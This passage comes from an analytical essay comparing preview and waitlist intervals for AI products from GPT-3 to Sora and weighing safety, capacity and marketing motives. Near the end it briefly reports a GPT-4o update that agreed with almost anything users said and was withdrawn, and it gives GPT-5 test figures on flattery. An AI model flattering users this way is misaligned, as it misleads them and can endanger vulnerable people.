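These safeguards can't all explain the timing, because OpenAI was already reviewing applications by September 2020, fourteen months before it dropped the waitlist. The Instruct models, the question-answering tools and the filter are more likely explanations, since OpenAI had added them within the previous year. But its announcement included no measurements, such as how often the filter caught harmful text, so outsiders could not judge whether the safeguards had reached a required standard or OpenAI simply felt ready to grow.

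OpenAI clarified its rules at the same time. It banned adult content because its system could not reliably distinguish harmful from acceptable uses, but said it planned to allow some of this material as the system improved. The rules also prohibited political campaigning, spam and malware.

After the waitlist ended, a business still needed OpenAI's approval to sell a product built on GPT-3. The preview was over under the access rule, but such a business waited longer than 525 days.

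### GitHub Copilot

GitHub, which Microsoft owns, opened a "technical preview" of Copilot with limited places on 29 June 2021 (GitHub, 2021). Copilot suggests lines of code as a programmer types. It ran on Codex, an OpenAI model trained on a large amount of public source code. According to Marzouk's *GitHub Copilot is an AI tool that helps devs*, GitHub wanted to learn how people used the tool and what it would take to run it at scale, and planned a paid version if the preview went well.

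On 21 June 2022, after a 357-day preview, GitHub made Copilot available to all individual developers for $10 a month or $100 a year, and free to verified students and the maintainers of popular open-source projects (GitHub, 2022). Companies had to wait until later in the year.

By then more than 1.2 million developers had taken part in the Copilot preview. GitHub reported that, in popular languages such as Python, Copilot was writing nearly 40% of the code in files where programmers had turned it on. At this scale, the preview was limited only in that GitHub could still turn people away. It also gave GitHub many regular users to whom it could sell subscriptions. People in the preview kept free access until 22 August.

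The 357 days between Copilot's limited preview and general availability measure the wait for a product. People could have gained access to Codex, the underlying model, another way, so Copilot fits better in a comparison of products than in one of models.

### DALL·E 2 from 200 users to everyone

DALL·E 2 produces images from written descriptions. Before training it, OpenAI removed the most explicit pictures from the training data. Vox reported that filtering out sexual images made the model produce fewer images of women in general. OpenAI's *DALL·E 2 pre-training mitigations* describes how the company tried to correct for such effects.

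In February 2022, OpenAI asked 23 outside researchers to look for flaws in DALL·E 2. One of their main recommendations was to limit access to trusted users at first, and OpenAI followed it. This is a rare case where the public record connects a limited preview to advice from outside testers.

OpenAI announced DALL·E 2 on 6 April 2022 and gave access to 200 artists, researchers and other trusted users. Vox counted about 400 people with access, including OpenAI employees and board members. Nobody could use the images commercially, which was stricter than the early rules for GPT-3.

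OpenAI's Miles Brundage told Vox that the company hoped to learn from real use, but that some of its researchers were also eager to release DALL·E 2 because others were catching up. In its account of the risks, OpenAI noted that even a harmless preview might encourage competitors to invest more in similar technology. Limiting the number of users does not prevent this, because competitors only need to see the pictures.

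On 18 May 2022, OpenAI began admitting up to 1,000 people a week to DALL·E 2 from the waitlist. Users had made more than 3 million images by then, as Jang reported in *DALL·E 2 research preview update* (2022). Fewer than 0.05% of downloaded or publicly shared images had been flagged as possible violations. Human reviewers confirmed about 30% of those flags and deactivated the accounts responsible.

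The percentages imply at most about 1,500 flags and 450 confirmed violations, even if users had downloaded or shared all 3 million images. OpenAI used what it learned to improve its text filters and its automatic detection of violations. It had also asked users not to share realistic images that included faces. It believed this had limited harm, and kept the rule for new users.

OpenAI changed DALL·E 2 again on 18 July 2022, just before it let in far more people through a paid beta (ForkLog, *OpenAI reduces bias and enhances safety in DALL-E 2*, 2022). It introduced a technique to make the people in images more diverse when a user asked for, say, a firefighter without naming a race or gender. In an internal evaluation, users became 12 times more likely to say that the images included people of diverse backgrounds, according to OpenAI's *Reducing bias and improving safety in DALL·E 2*. Early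 users had helped by flagging biased images.

By this point, OpenAI was blocking uploads of realistic faces and had also started to reject attempts to depict public figures. In April and May, it had relied partly on asking users to behave responsibly. With many more users about to join, it had the software refuse such requests automatically.

The DALL·E 2 beta opened on 20 July 2022, when OpenAI began inviting one million people from the waitlist over the following weeks. At the earlier rate of 1,000 people a week, OpenAI would have admitted about 9,000 in the nine weeks since 18 May, roughly a hundredth of the number invited to the beta.

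DALL·E 2's content policy at the time restricted political images broadly, banning even pictures of ballot boxes and protests. Its product manager, Joanne Jang, said that OpenAI was still refining the policy, Michigan Public (2022) reported. OpenAI relaxed its rules on commercial use, however, and users could now sell their images, including those they had made during the research preview.

They also got fewer images for free. Willison's *First impressions of DALL-E, generating images from text* (2022) reports that in June a programmer newly off the waitlist could make 50 images a day, or about 1,500 a month. The beta gave each user 50 free credits in the first month and 15 a month after that. Each credit covered one set of four images, so the free allowance was 200 images in the first month and 60 in each later month. Users could buy about 460 more images for $15, or roughly three cents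 each. OpenAI presented the slow widening of access mainly as a matter of safety, but the smaller allowance suggests that the cost of running the model also mattered.

OpenAI removed the waitlist on 28 September, about 175 days after the announcement, so anyone could sign up and start immediately. More than 1.5 million people were already using DALL·E 2. OpenAI attributed the change to filters that had become better at rejecting sexual and violent requests, and to new techniques for detecting and stopping misuse. Unlike in May, it gave no violation rates. Developers still had to wait for an API, which OpenAI was testing with several customers.

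### Errors in OpenAI's timelines

The timeline at the end of the September post gives earlier dates than OpenAI's own announcements. It places the first weekly admissions in April 2022 and the paid beta in June, but the announcements of those steps are dated 18 May and 20 July. It also places the start of the research preview in March, while the post's main text gives April.

The timeline in OpenAI's August 2019 post on GPT-2 has the same fault. It puts the first release in January 2019, although the announcement is dated 14 February, and it puts the release of the 355M model in April instead of May. Since both timelines are a month early at several steps, the most likely cause is a technical error in how the website displays dates.

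The dated announcements are the better source for both models. Taking the start of DALL·E 2's preview from the timeline would give an interval of 181 to 211 days instead of 175.

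## Same-day launches and the remaining previews, 2022–2025

OpenAI launched ChatGPT without a waitlist on 30 November 2022, nine weeks after ending the one for DALL·E 2. Anyone in a supported country could sign up and use it for free. Many of the best-known models of the next three years also opened to the public on launch day, although several chatbots had waitlists in 2023 and a few later models went to testers first.

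### Why OpenAI opened ChatGPT to everyone

OpenAI (2022) called ChatGPT a research preview and said it wanted users' feedback on the chatbot's strengths and weaknesses, especially on harmful answers that came up in ordinary use. It also ran a feedback contest with prizes of up to $500 in API credits. The underlying model belonged to the GPT-3.5 series, which had already finished training in early 2022.

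OpenAI was also worried about rivals. Picciano (2023), in *ChatGPT Is Kicking Off an A.I. Arms Race!*, reprinted a column by Kevin Roose of the New York Times, who had spoken to current and former employees. They told him that GPT-4 was nearly ready in mid-November 2022 and that OpenAI planned to release it early the next year. Some executives feared another company would release a chatbot before then, and thought feedback on an older model would help them improve GPT-4. ChatGPT came out 13 days after they gave staff the assignment. Roose's sources were anonymous and OpenAI declined to comment, but Briefly's *The World Still Hasn't Made Sense of ChatGPT* likewise reports that chief executive Sam Altman hoped to beat a competitor and to see how ordinary people would use the technology.

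A Forbes article quoted by Willison (2025) reported that OpenAI shelved the chatbot that autumn to work on tools for particular fields. The company reversed that decision in November, after those tools failed to catch on internally and Stable Diffusion and similar products had set off a boom in AI.

The people who built ChatGPT put less weight on rivals. In The Verge's *Inside the launch — and future — of ChatGPT* (2024), two of them recalled that some colleagues wanted to wait for something more polished, especially after Meta had withdrawn its Galactica model for generating false research. OpenAI co-founder John Schulman cast the deciding vote for an early launch. He and Altman both believed in getting AI into people's hands quickly. This belief, the desire for feedback and competition with rivals could all have contributed to the early launch.

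Before launching ChatGPT, the team shared a prototype with about 50 friends and family members, about 10% of whom used it every day. The public didn't know about this test, so ChatGPT's preview interval is zero. The test was also far smaller than DALL·E 2's preview, which started with 200 users.

Most of the system already existed when Schulman made the decision, but nobody had tested its security, so the team spent much of the remaining two weeks on red-teaming. According to an account in The Atlantic quoted by Willison (2023), many OpenAI employees who were not directly involved, including some in safety roles, didn't notice the launch.

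In an internal poll, most OpenAI employees guessed that ChatGPT would attract between 10,000 and 50,000 people, The Verge reported. They expected the open launch to reach far fewer people than the DALL·E 2 beta, to which OpenAI had invited a million people while it still had a waitlist. These low expectations make the decision to launch openly look less reckless, but they also mean that OpenAI hadn't planned for the more than one million people who used ChatGPT in its first five days.

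Users in Japan crashed the ChatGPT site within hours of its launch. New Savanna (2023) quotes a New York Times account of engineers taking computing power from other projects to keep up. OpenAI let everyone sign up instead of using a waitlist, which would have spread the demand over weeks. Many users saw an error page saying that ChatGPT was at capacity.

### The waitlists of 2023

Google was more cautious at first. When ChatGPT launched, Google was offering LaMDA only in a test environment, and its sister company DeepMind had decided for security reasons not to release the chatbot Sparrow, according to The Decoder's *ChatGPT is a GPT-3 chatbot from OpenAI that you can test now*. Ten weeks later, Google and Microsoft started limited previews of rival chatbots within a day of each other. Anthropic, which had held back its chatbot Claude in 2022, followed in March 2023.

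| Product | Limited preview began | Open to everyone | Days |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google Bard | 6 February 2023 | 10 May 2023 | 93 |
| Bing Chat | 7 February 2023 | 4 May 2023 (officially) | 86 |
| Claude, from Anthropic itself | 14 March 2023 | 11 July 2023 | 119 |

All three waits were shorter than DALL·E 2's 175 days, which had been the shortest of the main previews of 2019 to 2022.

**Bing Chat.** On 7 February, Microsoft (2023) let everyone try some sample queries but made them join a waitlist for the full chatbot. It planned to admit millions of people within weeks. A week later, Yusuf Mehdi, a Microsoft executive, said the company was keeping the preview limited to "test, learn, and improve". OnMSFT reported that people got priority if they made Bing and Microsoft's Edge browser their defaults and installed the Bing app. Mehdi said this was to "optimize the initial experience", but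 it also served Microsoft's marketing by rewarding people for switching from Google.

The end date is less certain than the start date. Axios' *AI-powered Bing ditches waitlist, adds images and video* (2023) dates the end of the waitlist to 4 May, and Microsoft confirmed that anyone with a Microsoft account could sign in. But Fortune had reported on 16 March that Bing was open to everyone. Microsoft may by then have been admitting applicants immediately without formally ending the waitlist. In that case the interval was 37 days under the access rule, and any average that includes Bing should be calculated once with each figure.

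By May, people had held more than half a billion chats with Bing. Microsoft credited the preview with helping it expand, and said it was changing the product every week in response to feedback. It had also added safeguards based on what it saw, but gave no figures showing how much safer Bing had become.

Google released **Bard** in two restricted stages, to trusted testers from 6 February and through a waitlist from 21 March. In *Try Bard and share your feedback*, Hsiao and Collins (2023) wrote that the next step in improving Bard was to get feedback from more people. They also said that Google limited the number of exchanges in each conversation to try to keep Bard helpful and on topic.

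Google removed the waitlist on 10 May and opened Bard to more than 180 countries and territories (Hsiao, 2023, *What's ahead for Bard*). The Next Web reported that the European Union was not included. The gap is still 93 days, but people in the EU had to wait longer.

Fortune pointed out that false or disturbing answers could damage the reputation of Google's search engine, and with it the company's advertising business. OpenAI had no comparable business to protect when it launched ChatGPT.

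The timeline for **Claude** is the hardest of the three to establish. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude* (2023), published on 14 March, described a closed test over the previous few months with partners such as the software company Notion and the search engine DuckDuckGo. Anthropic also invited other businesses to request access. Tens of thousands of people joined the waitlist, an Anthropic representative told VentureBeat. Anthropic's *Claude 2* (2023) announced a new model on 11 July and opened sign-up for chat to people in the United States and the United Kingdom.

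But people could already use Claude through Poe, an app offering several chatbots from Quora, one of Anthropic's test partners. Poe had required an invitation since December, but it opened to anyone with an iPhone on 3 February, according to a TechCrunch report quoted by Gruber (2023). Five days later, Nieman Lab's *Is the future about one all-knowing AI or many?* (2023) described Claude as one of the chatbots in the app.

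Claude became generally available about 39 days before Anthropic announced the model, under the rule that the first open channel ends the interval. If Poe had included Claude since December, the preview lasted between 34 and 64 days. The 119 days measure only the wait for Anthropic's own service.

The other two figures also describe products better than they describe models. Google had replaced Bard's original model with a more capable one, PaLM 2, by the time it removed the waitlist. OpenAI had been selling GPT-4, the model behind Bing, since 14 March. The 2023 figures therefore overstate how long companies watched one model in limited use.

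### Who had access on the first day

From 2024, well-known text models commonly opened to the public on launch day, but not always to the same people.

| Model | Launch | Who could use it on the first day |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3 Opus and Sonnet | 4 March 2024 | Developers and Claude Pro subscribers; free users got Sonnet |
| GPT-4o, for text and image input | 13 May 2024 | Developers; OpenAI also began adding paid and free ChatGPT users |
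| DeepSeek-R1 | 20 January 2025 | Anyone, through a free chatbot, an API or a download of the weights |
| Claude Opus 4 | 22 May 2025 | Developers and Claude subscribers |
| GPT-5 | 7 August 2025 | Free and paid ChatGPT users, and developers |

Each of these models has an interval of zero.

Anthropic launched Claude 3 as a family of three models but released the smallest, Haiku, a little later. At the launch, it also announced that its API was "now generally available in 159 countries", according to AIwire's *Anthropic Introduces Claude 3 Model Family* (2024). This implies that developers had needed approval for at least part of the time since March 2023. They may have waited as long as 356 days for open access to the API, three times as long as the wait for Anthropic's chatbot. A same-day launch of a new model can therefore also end a long wait for the API that provides it.

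OpenAI's *Hello GPT‑4o* (2024) described GPT-4o as a model that could work with text, images and sound in real time. Developers could use it with text and images from its launch on 13 May, while ChatGPT users got it gradually. The voice and video features, which had impressed people most in the demonstration, had a limited preview. TechRadar's *ChatGPT’s big, free update with GPT-4o is rolling out now* reported that OpenAI planned to offer the new voice mode to some subscribers in the following weeks, and to let "a small group of trusted partners" use sound and video through the API.

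R1, from the Chinese company DeepSeek, had the most open launch of the five. DeepSeek published the weights immediately under a licence that allowed commercial use, whereas OpenAI had taken nine months to publish GPT-2's weights.

Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 without a public preview, even though it was the first model the company launched with the protections it calls AI Safety Level 3 (ASL-3). These included classifiers (programs that screen requests and answers for dangerous content) and stronger security for the model's weights. Tests had suggested that the model might help people without expertise make biological weapons. Anthropic hadn't established that Opus 4 needed the protections, but couldn't rule it out. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude 4* (2025) announced the model, which became available the same day at about 9:45 a.m. Pacific time, according to the AI industry newsletter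 Obsolete.

Some ChatGPT users seem to have tried GPT-5 before its launch without knowing it. OpenAI's *GPT-5 System Card* (2025), published on launch day, includes results from "early A/B tests" on real traffic. An A/B test gives some users a new version of a product and compares the results with those of users of the old one. OpenAI found that flattery and excessive agreement were less common with GPT-5's main fast model than with GPT-4o, by 69% among free users and 75% among paying users.

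OpenAI doesn't say how long the tests lasted or how many people took part. The tests were private, so they don't change GPT-5's interval, but they gave OpenAI some of the evidence that a limited preview provides. A company with hundreds of millions of users can collect such evidence quickly and in private, whereas in 2020 OpenAI first had to recruit developers for GPT-3.

### o3 and the two Deep Think previews

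OpenAI returned to a limited preview with o3, a model trained to reason at length before it answers. It demonstrated the model on 20 December 2024 and invited safety researchers to apply by 10 January for early access. It released o3 to subscribers and developers on 16 April 2025, 117 days after the demonstration. The preview was probably shorter than that, because researchers first had to apply and wait for approval.

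Safety testing probably doesn't account for the whole wait for o3. In February, Altman announced that OpenAI would make o3 part of GPT-5 instead of releasing it separately. He reversed this in early April, less than two weeks before the release. OpenAI also kept changing the model, so the o3 it released in April differed from the one it had demonstrated in December. OpenAI showed the smaller o3-mini on the same day as o3 and also offered it to safety researchers, but released it on 31 January, after a wait of at most 42 days.

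Google used limited previews for Deep Think, a mode that has a Gemini model explore several lines of reasoning in parallel before answering. Google announced the Gemini 2.5 version on 20 May 2025 and planned to give trusted testers access while it ran further safety evaluations. Subscribers to Google AI Ultra, a plan that cost about $250 a month, got the mode on 1 August. Google announced the Gemini 3 version on 18 November, again held it back for safety testing, and released it to Ultra subscribers on 4 December.

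| | Gemini 2.5 Deep Think | Gemini 3 Deep Think |
|---|---|---|
| Announced, with early access for testers | 20 May 2025 | 18 November 2025 |
| Open to Google AI Ultra subscribers | 1 August 2025 | 4 December 2025 |
| Days, at most | 73 | 16 |

This comparison is unusually fair because the company, the kind of feature, the stated reason for the delay and the subscription plan were the same both times. Differences between companies or products therefore can't explain why the wait fell by 78%. Comparing GPT-3 with GPT-5 would compare a small company's developer tool with an update to one of the world's most popular apps.

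The start dates are uncertain because Google announced that testers would get access but not the day they got it. This is unlikely to reverse the result, because the first interval would be as short as 16 days only if testers had waited until 16 July, eight weeks after the announcement. It is also unclear whether the November testers were using Deep Think for their own purposes or only looking for faults on Google's behalf. If they were only looking for faults, they count as hired testers and the second interval is zero, which makes the fall larger.

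Two intervals can't establish a trend, however. Google may have taken longer the first time because the mode was new, and teams usually get faster when they repeat a process. This alone could explain much of the difference. Google may also have still been improving the mode, as the version it released in August was better than the one it had announced in May. Both intervals also measure the release of a feature, not a model, since anyone could already use Gemini 2.5 Pro and Gemini 3 Pro without Deep Think.

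### Explanations for the change

**Competition** is the best-supported explanation, at least for 2022 and 2023. Stability AI published the weights of Stable Diffusion on 22 August 2022, while DALL·E 2 still had a waitlist. From then on, anyone with a suitable computer could generate images without OpenAI's permission or filters. The waitlist could still limit misuse of DALL·E 2, but it did much less to limit how many people could make realistic fake pictures.

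OpenAI removed the waitlist 37 days later and attributed this to better safeguards. The timing alone can't show whether Stable Diffusion made it hurry. The evidence of competitive pressure is stronger for ChatGPT, because accounts in Forbes and the New York Times link the decision to launch it to developments at other companies.

ChatGPT then put pressure on OpenAI's rivals. Google declared a "code red" and sped up work on many of its AI products, according to the column that Picciano reprinted. According to an article republished by the AI Now Institute, a policy research organisation, ChatGPT probably pushed other companies to release their models. The institute's managing director, Sarah Myers West, called the competition "a race to the bottom" and worried that companies were releasing products before anyone fully understood them.

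Pressure from rivals doesn't always lead to a same-day launch. Google was under more of it than almost any other company in early 2023 and still restricted access to Bard for 93 days. The evidence that competition led to same-day launches in 2024 and 2025 is mostly circumstantial. By then, people on one company's waitlist could use another company's chatbot, so a waitlist would lose a company more customers than before. This is a plausible reason to avoid one, but there are no inside accounts of those decisions like those about ChatGPT.

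Companies could also reuse safeguards from earlier models. OpenAI wrote that lessons from GPT-3 and Codex had shaped ChatGPT's protections. It had trained the chatbot with human feedback to give fewer harmful and untruthful answers, and it used an existing filter to warn about or block some kinds of unsafe content. As a precaution, before GPT-5's launch, it activated the biological and chemical safeguards it had used for an earlier product, ChatGPT agent.

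If this explanation is right, we would expect companies to release familiar kinds of product immediately but still restrict new ones, whose misuse they have had less chance to study. Several launches fit this pattern. OpenAI released GPT-4o's text features immediately but held back audio and video, and it gave its video generator Sora to selected testers before the public. Google released its main Gemini models directly but not Deep Think. Claude Opus 4 fits less well, because Anthropic released it directly even though it was the first launch to use the company's ASL-3 protections.

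Safeguards that worked for an earlier model may also work less well for the next one. In OpenAI's tests, GPT-5's main fast model was significantly more likely than GPT-4o to produce threatening hate speech and content about sexual exploitation. OpenAI's reviewers considered the sexual content low in severity. The company released the model anyway and promised improvements.

That decision relied on OpenAI's ability to correct a hosted model after launch. A few months earlier, after an update made GPT-4o agree with almost anything users told it, OpenAI withdrew the update and changed the instructions included in every conversation with the remaining version. Obsolete reported that, days before, an OpenAI employee had boasted that the company had never shipped an update to its main GPT-4o line so quickly. OpenAI corrected the model quickly, but only after the public had been using the faulty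 version, which Rolling Stone reported could be dangerous for people with mental illness.

The ability to correct a hosted model after launch can't by itself explain why the intervals changed. OpenAI could correct GPT-3 in the same way, but kept the model behind a waitlist for 525 days. DeepSeek released R1 to everyone on the first day, even though it couldn't correct the downloadable version. At most, hosting makes a same-day launch less risky for a company that already has another reason to want one.

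**More computing capacity** doesn't explain the launch that started the change, even though a company that can serve everyone doesn't need a queue. OpenAI had too little capacity for ChatGPT, which still had frequent outages two months after launch because it ran out of processing power. Altman put the cost of an average conversation at a few cents, which Roose estimated would add up to millions of dollars a week.

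Companies also made their models cheaper to run. Google launched Bard with a small version of LaMDA because it needed much less computing power. Pichai expected this to let the company serve more users and collect more feedback. According to VentureBeat, OpenAI offered GPT-4o to developers at half the price and twice the speed of GPT-4 Turbo. The lower price doesn't prove that the model cost less to run, but OpenAI also gave it to free users, which would have been hard to afford if each answer had cost as much as before.

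The larger change may be in how companies ration capacity. OpenAI used a waitlist to limit how many people could use DALL·E 2. It opened GPT-4o to everyone but limited how much each person could use it, giving Plus subscribers up to five times as many messages as free users. GPT-5 sends simple questions to a fast model and harder ones to a slower model that reasons for longer. Users who reach their limit can continue with a smaller version, whereas ChatGPT's first users often saw an error page.

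## Telling safety, computing capacity and marketing apart

A waitlist looks the same to outsiders whether a company is fixing a dangerous fault, waiting for chips or letting demand build up. The company's explanation is only a starting point, because citing caution sounds better than admitting a shortage. Outsiders can judge the reason more reliably by asking five questions, most of which they can usually answer from announcements, price lists and news reports.

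### Five questions to ask about a preview

| Question | Answer that suggests safety | Answer that suggests computing capacity | Answer that suggests marketing |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. What did the company say would end the preview? | A safeguard or a test result | More chips, or a model that costs less to run | A launch event, or nothing definite |
| 2. What changed on the day it ended? | A new filter, rule or monitoring system | More servers, or limits on each person's use | A price or a sales campaign |
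| 3. Who got in first? | Experts who look for faults | The highest payers | Influencers, journalists or famous customers |
| 4. Could money alone buy access? | No | Often yes | Often yes, through a more expensive plan |
| 5. Did waiting cost the company anything? | Yes, it turned away customers it could have served | Little, since it couldn't have served more people | No, waiting increased demand |

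Marketing includes both attracting attention and steering people towards paid plans.

A company's stated condition for ending a preview is most useful if outsiders can check whether the company met it. OpenAI said it would admit people to DALL·E 2 faster as its confidence in its safety system grew, but outsiders could not measure that confidence. A promise to open a model "when it is ready" is even less useful, because a company could make it whatever its motive. Companies also revise their plans. OpenAI, for example, adopted its staged plan for GPT-2 three months after it began withholding the model.

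The end of a preview is often more informative, because something probably changed to prompt it. But companies announce new safety filters and seldom announce new servers, so the public record can overstate the role of safety. A safeguard also explains the timing only if it was new. When OpenAI ended GPT-3's waitlist, for example, it listed application reviews that were already in place. If a company starts charging on the day a preview ends, it may have used the preview to win customers, but it may also need the income to pay for extra computing capacity.

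The choice of early users can serve both testing and marketing. An artist who tests an image generator for faults also makes pictures that advertise it. A company's requests to early users are therefore better evidence of its purpose than the users' professions. A company that wants to find faults will ask testers to report them and let testers publish criticism.

A preview open to anyone with a credit card does little to keep out criminals, who can pay too. But a company may refuse to sell access for reasons other than safety. OpenAI attributed the waitlist for GPT-4's API to limited capacity, and developers couldn't pay to skip it. Payment can also work as a weak safety check, because it leaves a record that the company can trace. This may be one reason OpenAI first opened the API to developers with a history of successful payments, though those developers were also likely to spend more.

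A company loses sales by waiting only if it could have served the people it turned away. If it has no spare chips, it loses nothing by calling its waitlist a precaution. Outsiders rarely know how many chips a company has, so they cannot easily tell whether caution or a shortage explains the wait. The same doubt has come up over Claude Mythos Preview, a model that Anthropic restricted in 2026. *AI #162* suggests that the high cost of running the model was a further obstacle to its release.

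After answering the questions, an outsider can rate each motive as main, contributing, unlikely or impossible to judge, since more than one can contribute to a preview. A company's stated prices and access conditions deserve more weight than its explanations for the preview, because customers soon notice if it misstates prices or conditions.

### Costly signals

The question about cost comes from research on how people judge intentions they can't observe. *Decoding Intentions* (Imbrie, Daniels and Toner, 2023), written for the Georgetown research centre CSET, applies this research to AI. It defines costly signals as statements or actions for which the sender will suffer a political, reputational or monetary loss if it backs down or breaks its promise. Any company can say it is careful, so a claim of restraint is more credible when it involves a loss that a careless company would be less willing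 to accept.

A signal is informative only if dishonest senders find it harder to produce than honest senders do. *Does AI Cheapen Talk?*, which cites the economist Michael Spence's 1973 work, explains that employers can learn about a candidate's talent from a job application only if some candidates need more knowledge and effort than others to produce one. In the same way, a long waitlist is weak evidence of a company's caution if a company that had run out of chips would have kept the same one.

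CSET describes four kinds of costly signal:

- **Tying hands** means making a public commitment, such as a promise to test models, that would be embarrassing to break.
- **Sunk costs** come at the start, as when a company or government invests heavily in testing facilities.
- **Installment costs** come later, for example when a developer has to keep proving that its systems meet a standard.
- **Reducible costs** also come at the start, but the sender can recover them over time. Investment in models that are easier to interpret is one example.

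A single preview can combine several of these. If a company promises to keep a model restricted until its filter reaches a published accuracy, it makes a commitment that is hard to back out of, and it then loses sales every month that the filter falls short.

*Decoding Intentions* gives **Claude's delay in 2022** as its example of a signal that worked. Anthropic finished training the first version of Claude in the summer of 2022 but didn't release it. It cited the need for more internal safety testing and a wish not to start a dangerous race, according to Cliffipedia, a copy of Wikipedia. OpenAI launched ChatGPT that November, and Anthropic announced Claude the following March. *Decoding Intentions* classes the delay as an installment cost, arguing that Anthropic made its commitment to safety more credible by giving up possible revenue. In this reading, Anthropic wanted to promote responsible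 norms in the industry and did not expect to recover the money through a larger market share.

The delay may have hurt Anthropic less than this suggests. The company had announced $580 million in funding in April 2022, so it could afford to wait. By March 2023, OpenAI had also shown how many people wanted a chatbot, which made Anthropic's launch less risky.

Anthropic may also have recovered some of what it lost through the delay if customers chose Claude partly because the company seemed careful. Heidy Khlaaf, chief AI scientist at the AI Now Institute, has said that Anthropic used a "veneer of safety" to market itself, according to the institute's *AI company Anthropic amends core safety principle amid growing competition in sector*.

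However, a later benefit doesn't show that Anthropic delayed Claude to get it. Anthropic hadn't announced Claude in the summer of 2022, so withholding the model brought it little publicity at the time. But the secrecy also made the delay a weaker signal, because outsiders couldn't credit Anthropic for a sacrifice they didn't know about. Most of the delay also falls outside Claude's preview interval, because the model was still unannounced.

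**GPT-4's system card** described the model's risks and safety tests. In it, OpenAI disclosed that people could try to identify private individuals by combining GPT-4 with outside data, and that the model could make some steps of a cyberattack cheaper. *Decoding Intentions* found that researchers interested in these risks received the card well, but that it was less successful at showing a commitment to safety. The paper attributes this to the launch of ChatGPT four months earlier, which had overshadowed the card. Competitors had responded to ChatGPT by trying to speed up or get around their own safety and ethics reviews, and Google had created a fast-track "green lane" for new products.

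Helen Toner, one of the paper's three authors, sat on OpenAI's board at the time. In an email seen by the New York Times, Altman complained that the paper seemed to criticise OpenAI's safety efforts while praising Anthropic's. He considered this dangerous because the Federal Trade Commission, a US regulator, was investigating OpenAI over its training data. Toner defended the paper as an academic analysis of how the public can understand the intentions of companies and countries. Altman's objection was about the damage a board member's criticism could do, so it doesn't show whether the criticism was correct.

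A better objection to the paper's verdict is that it judges the system card largely by the effects of another product, ChatGPT. The paper notes that OpenAI's customers were already using GPT-3.5, the technology behind ChatGPT, which may be why OpenAI didn't publish equally detailed tests for the chatbot. The card also had a drawback for OpenAI, since it gave critics and regulators a list of GPT-4's weaknesses in the company's own words. OpenAI may also have given up sales by spending more than six months on safety work between the end of GPT-4's training and its launch. But describing a risk in the card didn't commit the company to doing anything about it.

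CSET's *Summary of Decoding Intentions* warns that not all signals are intentional and that companies may think about costs differently from governments. A launch can therefore change how rivals behave even if the company meant it as a quiet experiment, as OpenAI did with ChatGPT.

### GPT-4.5 and the shortage of chips

OpenAI released GPT-4.5 as a "research preview" on 27 February 2025, first to developers and subscribers to ChatGPT Pro, which cost $200 a month. Subscribers to Plus, a cheaper plan, had to wait until the following week. According to Quartz, Altman wrote that OpenAI had wanted to launch on both plans at once but was "out of GPUs", the chips that run AI models.

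OpenAI needed tens of thousands more GPUs before it could offer GPT-4.5 to Plus subscribers, according to Thurrott's *OpenAI Makes its GPT 4.5 Model Available for ChatGPT Plus Members*. This was an unusually specific condition for ending the wait, although outsiders couldn't check how many GPUs OpenAI had.

OpenAI began adding Plus subscribers the next week, as planned, and expected to finish within three days. It didn't attribute the wider access to a new safeguard. It also blamed slow responses in ChatGPT on a lack of processing power, according to TechSpot (2025). Users could notice the slowness, but the explanation came from OpenAI.

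OpenAI gave GPT-4.5 first to its highest-paying subscribers, and anyone willing to pay $200 could become one. Fortune (2025) reported that OpenAI charged developers 15 to 30 times as much for the model as for GPT-4o. A high price can be a way to make money, but this one also fits Altman's description of GPT-4.5 as "giant" and "expensive."

Delaying GPT-4.5 for Plus subscribers probably cost OpenAI very little. They already paid a fixed monthly fee, so giving them the model a week earlier would have raised OpenAI's costs without immediately raising its income. Impatient subscribers could upgrade to Pro, which would have brought in more money. The shortage was therefore good for sales, even if OpenAI would have preferred to avoid it.

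Safety concerns are unlikely to explain why OpenAI offered GPT-4.5 to Pro subscribers before Plus subscribers. In the model's system card, OpenAI (2025) wrote that its tests had found no significant increase in risk compared with existing models. It also said that GPT-4.5 was "not a frontier model" and scored below several earlier OpenAI products on most tests for dangerous capabilities.

Computing capacity was the main reason OpenAI gave GPT-4.5 first to people on its more expensive plan, and sales may have contributed. The label "research preview" is misleading, because OpenAI's stated aim of learning about the model's strengths and limitations doesn't explain this order. Since anyone could buy access on the first day, GPT-4.5's preview interval is zero.

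### Sora, its testers and its artists

OpenAI first showed Sora, which generates videos from written descriptions, on 15 February 2024. It gave access only to selected testers, as Campus Technology's *OpenAI Testing AI-Generated Voice Mimicry in Limited Private Preview* (2024) noted. Some were specialists who looked for harmful uses, and others were visual artists, designers and film-makers, whom OpenAI asked how to make the model more useful for creative work. OpenAI released Sora to paying ChatGPT subscribers on 9 December, 298 days later.

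Giving specialists access suggests a safety motive. The artists could find faults too, but their videos also showed Sora's abilities to a public that couldn't yet try it.

On 26 November, some of the artists protested by putting a tool online that let anyone make videos with Sora. In an open letter, they accused OpenAI of using them as unpaid testers and for publicity. They also objected to needing OpenAI's approval before sharing their videos. OpenAI suspended early access within hours and said that participation was voluntary, with no obligation to give feedback.

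The approval rule is the best evidence for a marketing motive, because a company that controls what testers publish can show the public only good results. But the rule could also have been a precaution, since OpenAI had reason to check realistic videos before they spread in an election year. The protest shows that some participants felt used, but they couldn't know why OpenAI had set up the programme. Unlike the LLaMA leak, the protest didn't end the preview interval, because OpenAI was hosting Sora and could cut off access again.

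OpenAI's product chief, Kevin Weil, explained the delay in an online question-and-answer session in October 2024, saying that the company still had to improve the model, deal with safety problems such as impersonation, and find more computing capacity.

The December release fits that explanation. OpenAI launched a faster version of Sora and restricted uploads of images of people, so both the cost of running the model and its safeguards had changed. OpenAI still had to suspend new sign-ups because of high demand.

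The public couldn't buy access to Sora before December, which makes a simple sales motive less likely. OpenAI probably also lost customers to companies already selling video generators, but only if it had enough chips to serve them, and Weil's answer suggests it didn't. Safety and computing capacity both contributed to the delay. Marketing probably influenced who got early access, but little evidence suggests that it lengthened the preview.

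### Voice Engine, still restricted in 2026

OpenAI's Voice Engine can imitate a person's voice from a 15-second recording. On 29 March 2024, OpenAI announced a small preview and said it would not release the technology widely for now because of the potential for misuse (*Navigating the Challenges and Opportunities of Synthetic Voices*, 2024). Fortune (2024) reported that authorities in New Hampshire were already investigating automated calls to thousands of voters that imitated President Joe Biden's voice.

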